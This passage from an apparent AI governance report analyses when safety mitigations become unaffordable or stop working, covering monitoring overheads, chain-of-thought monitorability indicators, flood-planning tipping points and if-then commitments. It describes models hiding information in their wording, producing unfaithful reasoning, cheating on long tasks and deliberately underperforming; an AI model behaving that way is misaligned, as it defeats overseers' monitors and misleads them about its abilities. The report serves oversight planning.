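Small errors in the cost estimate matter. If monitoring would really cost 6% today instead of 5%, the crossing comes after about 17 and a half months, and the deadline has already passed. Preparation that shortens the lead time by a year gives the developer another year to decide, and a method that halves the cost gives it two.

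A mitigation can also stop working while the developer can still afford it. If its effect $E$ decays exponentially at a rate $d$ per year, it reaches the minimum useful level, $E_{\min}$, after $\ln(E/E_{\min})/d$ years. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of sabotage attempts, is worth having until that falls to 60%, and weakens at a rate of 0.3 per year. It will be useful for about 16 months. In this example, the monitor would stop being useful before it became unaffordable, and an 18-month project to replace it should have begun two months ago.

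The budget is usually the hardest number to find, since a company may not know what it would give up until somebody asks. What it already gives up sets a lower limit. The formula assumes smooth growth, but a budget can drop suddenly when a rival releases a better model, so the formula is better suited to ranking mitigations by urgency than to choosing an exact date.

### Whether costs are actually rising

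The computing overhead of one mitigation with published figures has fallen steeply. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the company's screening system for weapons requests in February, with an overhead of 23.7%. The next design judged each answer together with the question that prompted it. This cut successful attacks by more than half in tests with human attackers, but Anthropic found that it increased computing by 50%. By January 2026 the company had reduced the overhead to about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a 40-fold reduction compared with the version that judged questions and answers together.

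In the formula's terms, the overhead shrank at a rate of about 3.4 a year. The first system would have exceeded a steady overhead budget of 10%, while the latest uses about a tenth of that budget. The formula gives a negative time here, so no crossing lies ahead. But anyone extrapolating from the first two designs would have predicted that the overhead of screening would soon be too high to sustain.

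Monitoring AI agents is a less reassuring case. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* put the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing (the computing that models use when they run) that OpenAI monitors. If monitored inference made up 30% of the company's total computing, monitoring would add about 6% to that total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a spokesperson as saying that the overhead reflects internal research.

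OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, including its internal coding agents and largest training runs. After the Hugging Face attack, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. The company has published only one overhead figure, so outsiders can't calculate a trend. But the wider coverage shows why total monitoring costs may not fall even if each check becomes cheaper.

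The total cost is the price of monitoring a unit of work multiplied by the amount of work monitored, so their growth rates add. Suppose better methods halve the price every year, a growth rate of −0.69, while the share of work that needs monitoring triples, a rate of 1.10. The total cost then grows at 0.41 a year, slightly faster than in the two-year example. This can't continue indefinitely, because coverage can't exceed 100%. A developer that already monitors nearly everything can expect cheaper methods to lower its costs.

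Adding safeguards late can be slow and expensive. OpenAI writes that bringing its research environments up to the new security standard required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays". About a month after the attack, the company had still not moved a significant number of Astra workloads to the stricter environments.

Some replacements for today's monitoring would take longer still. In *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, Watts and Sokol (2026) propose confining dangerous abilities, such as virology or hacking, to labelled parts of a model. A monitor could then detect when the model was using them, regardless of what the model wrote. Some combinations, such as virology and evading detection, would call for an immediate check. They report that a similar method cost about 6%, which might fit within many budgets.

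However, the developer would have to build these compartments during the model's main training. Watts and Sokol think adding them to a finished model may be possible but would probably work less well. Nobody has tested their design even on a small model, and dangerous knowledge could leak into the shared parts. A developer that expects readable reasoning to fail in two years would therefore need to start testing the replacement well before then, while the results can still affect the design of the next model.

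### Five indicators for readable reasoning

Outsiders need regular measurements from developers to apply the procedure to chain-of-thought monitoring. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose what to measure. They collected 21 candidate indicators and scored each from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how informative it is and whether an outsider could check it. They then chose indicators for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on.

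| Condition | Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning for complex work | Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | Naturalness | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects what the model actually computed | Faithfulness | Results from tests for three kinds of failure |
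| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | The share of harmful actions that escape |
| Reading it helps | Uplift | Results for monitors that see actions only, reasoning only, or both |

The conditions form a chain, so the earliest one to fail shows where to look for the cause. Checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful takes several tests, because the reasoning can mislead in different ways. The model may settle on an answer and then make up a justification, which tests with planted hints can reveal. The text may only support work the model does internally, in which case altering it won't change the answer as expected. Or the model may hide information in its choice of words, in which case rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning will make the model perform worse.

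Developers would have to report all three uplift results, because the gap between them can shrink for good or bad reasons. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of sabotage when it sees only actions and 85% when it also sees the reasoning. The gap would shrink from 25 points to 5 if the second figure fell to 65%, which would be bad news. It would also shrink to 5 if the first figure rose to 80%, in which case a developer could worry less about losing readable reasoning.

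Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three received full marks for uplift and partial marks for everything else. A partial mark typically meant that the developer had covered only one domain, used a research paper instead of its regular safety report, or provided summaries rather than raw data. Even the uplift figures are hard to compare, because each company uses its own tasks and measures.

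The disclosures do point in a similar direction. OpenAI reported the fall in Astra's monitorability, and Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though Argon's reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly better at controlling its reasoning than an earlier version. Without a common test, nobody can tell which company is losing this safeguard fastest.

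The scoring is partly a matter of judgement. The scale defines only its end points, and the two original authors assigned the scores themselves before consulting about ten researchers. The selection may still be sound, but the exact ranking deserves little weight. A larger gap is that the indicators have no thresholds for action. They would show that a monitor now misses 15% of harmful actions instead of 10%, but not whether anyone should respond. They also measure whether monitoring works, so a company would have to track the cost of monitoring and the budget for it separately.

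Disclosure also carries risks. Rivals could use raw reasoning to train their own models, and Anthropic warns that sharing details of its designs with outsiders could lead to leaks. Davies and Bearman therefore want to limit access to vetted groups, such as government testers and evaluators working inside companies. METR has already examined raw reasoning from several developers' internal models on agreed terms, so such access is feasible, at least on a small scale.

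### Adaptive policy pathways

Flood-defence planners have had longer to think about limits. They don't know how fast the sea will rise, and a dyke can take decades to approve and build. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for planning under such uncertainty. Planners commit to a few actions now, prepare others, and decide in advance what would make them switch.

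Every action has an *adaptation tipping point*, the conditions under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date when those conditions arrive is its *sell-by date*, which depends on how the future unfolds. Planners monitor *signposts*, such as sea level, and agree to act when a signpost reaches a set value, called a *trigger*. In this report's terms, a mitigation reaches its tipping point when it stops being affordable, and the trigger must come before then by at least the mitigation's lead time.

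The planners then draw a map like a metro map, with actions as lines and tipping points as terminal stations. In one invented example, the present policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners can switch to any of four actions. Actions A and D work for the full hundred years in every scenario. Action B works for only about five years before they have to switch again. Action C works for the full hundred years in every scenario but one. Planners can choose C and watch for that scenario, provided that switching to another action remains possible.

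Haasnoot and colleagues consider a rough estimate of timing enough, for example that a tipping point will arrive in about 50 years, at the earliest in 40 and at the latest in 60. For a safeguard that nobody can restore, the earliest date is the one to plan around.

A trigger can also lead to different kinds of action. If a monitor's results worsened, a developer might defend its plan by training a better monitor, correct the plan by limiting the model's hidden reasoning, or reassess whether to rely on reading the model's reasoning at all. Haasnoot and colleagues also include actions that take advantage of good news. An AI plan could have triggers for dropping a safeguard once a cheaper one makes it unnecessary, which would reduce the danger of locking in an obsolete rule.

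London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, uses such signposts. The Environment Agency, the public body responsible for the plan, tracks ten indicators, the first of which is sea level (Environment Agency, *Thames Estuary 2100*, 2016). It reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten (Environment Agency, *Taking an adaptive approach*).

The sea has risen about as fast as the original plan assumed. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) therefore keeps 2070 as the date for replacing the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that shuts out dangerous tides. But as the sea rises, the gates have to close more often. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that closing them too often causes problems for ships and water quality, and leaves too little time for maintenance, which makes the gates less reliable. With higher defences upstream, operators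 could leave the gates open for more tides.

The agency therefore moved the deadline for raising those defences from 2065 to 2050. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the agency also brought forward the decision on what will replace the Barrier, from 2050 to 2040, and that every option has to stay open until then. Planners will now have 30 years between that decision and the replacement date instead of 20.

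The most obvious indicator was on schedule, but strain on one piece of equipment moved the deadline. Similarly, a software company with overloaded reviewers could track how many changes people approve without comment, instead of waiting for faults to increase.

The Thames plan doesn't prove that the method works better than ordinary planning. Haasnoot and colleagues quote a warning that following one plan can't show this, because nobody sees how a competing plan would have done. The sea also rises slowly enough for a review every five years. In the example with six months left to decide, a developer would need a review at least every quarter, the frequency Davies and Bearman suggest if developers don't report with each new model.

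### If-then commitments

Legislatures could write triggers like these into if-then rules, and developers can adopt similar rules voluntarily. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to apply a specified safeguard, or to halt, once a model shows a specified ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies on how they would test for severe risks and respond to them. Four more joined later, and METR counted twelve published policies.

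Where a developer places the trigger largely determines what it has promised. Suppose an ability doubles every four months on some scale and becomes dangerous at 80. If the safeguard takes a year to build, the ability will double three times in the meantime, so work has to begin when a model scores 10. In general, with a danger level $D$, a lead time $L$ and a doubling time $d$, the trigger belongs at

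$$D \times 2^{-L/d}.$$

A developer that sets its trigger at 80 instead of 10 has promised to pause for up to a year, whether or not it realises this, because the safeguard will be a year away when the model becomes dangerous. Companies have found promises to pause the hardest to keep. With a trigger at 10, the developer only has to start building the safeguard, which is a much smaller sacrifice.

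A commitment also has to settle what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic faced this problem when its biology tests could neither establish nor rule out a serious danger. OpenAI's new monitoring rules address it explicitly. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts three teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

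OpenAI applied a similar rule to Astra itself. On 7 August it determined that the model might have critical cyber abilities and, without waiting for proof, required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. These rules are easier to follow than a promise to stop developing a model, because pausing a task may delay work by an afternoon and the staff responsible can act without asking the board.

### How triggers fail

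Some changes are too gradual to set off an alarm. Suppose each new model's monitorability score is 3% lower than its predecessor's, and a company investigates only if the score falls by more than 5% from one model to the next. The company will never investigate, even though the score will have fallen by 26% after ten models. Comparing every model with a fixed reference avoids this. Davies and Bearman worry about the same pattern across the industry, where a shift to hidden reasoning could continue with no outward sign until monitoring failed.

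Other changes come too suddenly to predict from earlier trends. Watts and Sokol note that for years models' ability to work without written reasoning grew about half as fast as their ability to work with it. Then Astra showed an enormous improvement in working without it. A company that had used the earlier trend to decide when to act would have discovered its mistake only after the model was finished. Testing prototypes and acting well before the expected date both give some protection.

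Earlier triggers bring more false alarms. If a company tests for a danger every quarter and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is about 64%. If the company acts only when an independent second test agrees, the chance of a needless response falls to about 5%. But if each test detects a real danger 90% of the time, requiring both lowers detection to 81%. The company can avoid much of this trade-off by taking a cheap step after one positive result, such as preparing the safeguard, and saving the expensive step for confirmation. The second test also has to be quick, because its result is useful only while the company can still act on it.

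People and models can both game a measure. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes AI agents that cheated in some of their apparently successful runs on long tasks. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, which can set off a false alarm. If a model deliberately does badly, a warranted alarm may not be raised. Watts and Sokol would extend OpenAI's rule against grading a model's reasoning to their own design, so developers would never penalise a model during training for what its monitor reports.

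To make gaming harder, Davies and Bearman specify what companies should disclose but not which test they should use. If a company improved its faithfulness score while its monitor missed more harmful actions, its published figures would be visibly inconsistent. But without a prescribed test, a company can choose one that flatters it, which is one reason the three developers' results are so hard to compare. Prescribing one shared test alongside each company's own choice would help with both problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, so someone independent would have to run the shared test or at least observe it.

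A trigger can also work as designed and have no effect. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached certain limits. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". In a milder case, OpenAI released Astra despite the model's loss of monitorability and drew criticism, including questions from a US senator. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

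Changing a date or trigger after setting it isn't always wrong. The Environment Agency changed several dates after a scheduled review, using indicators it had chosen years before, and the new dates were more demanding. A developer could similarly state in advance what evidence would justify changing a trigger, and require someone outside the company to confirm that evidence. Changing a limit because a rival has caught up wouldn't meet that standard unless the developer had openly included rivals among its conditions.

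It also helps if the trigger requires little at first. A company that has to devote 1% of its computing power to preparing a safeguard has hardly any reason to dispute whether a model scored 9 or 11. If the same score required it to halt sales, its managers would probably challenge the test.
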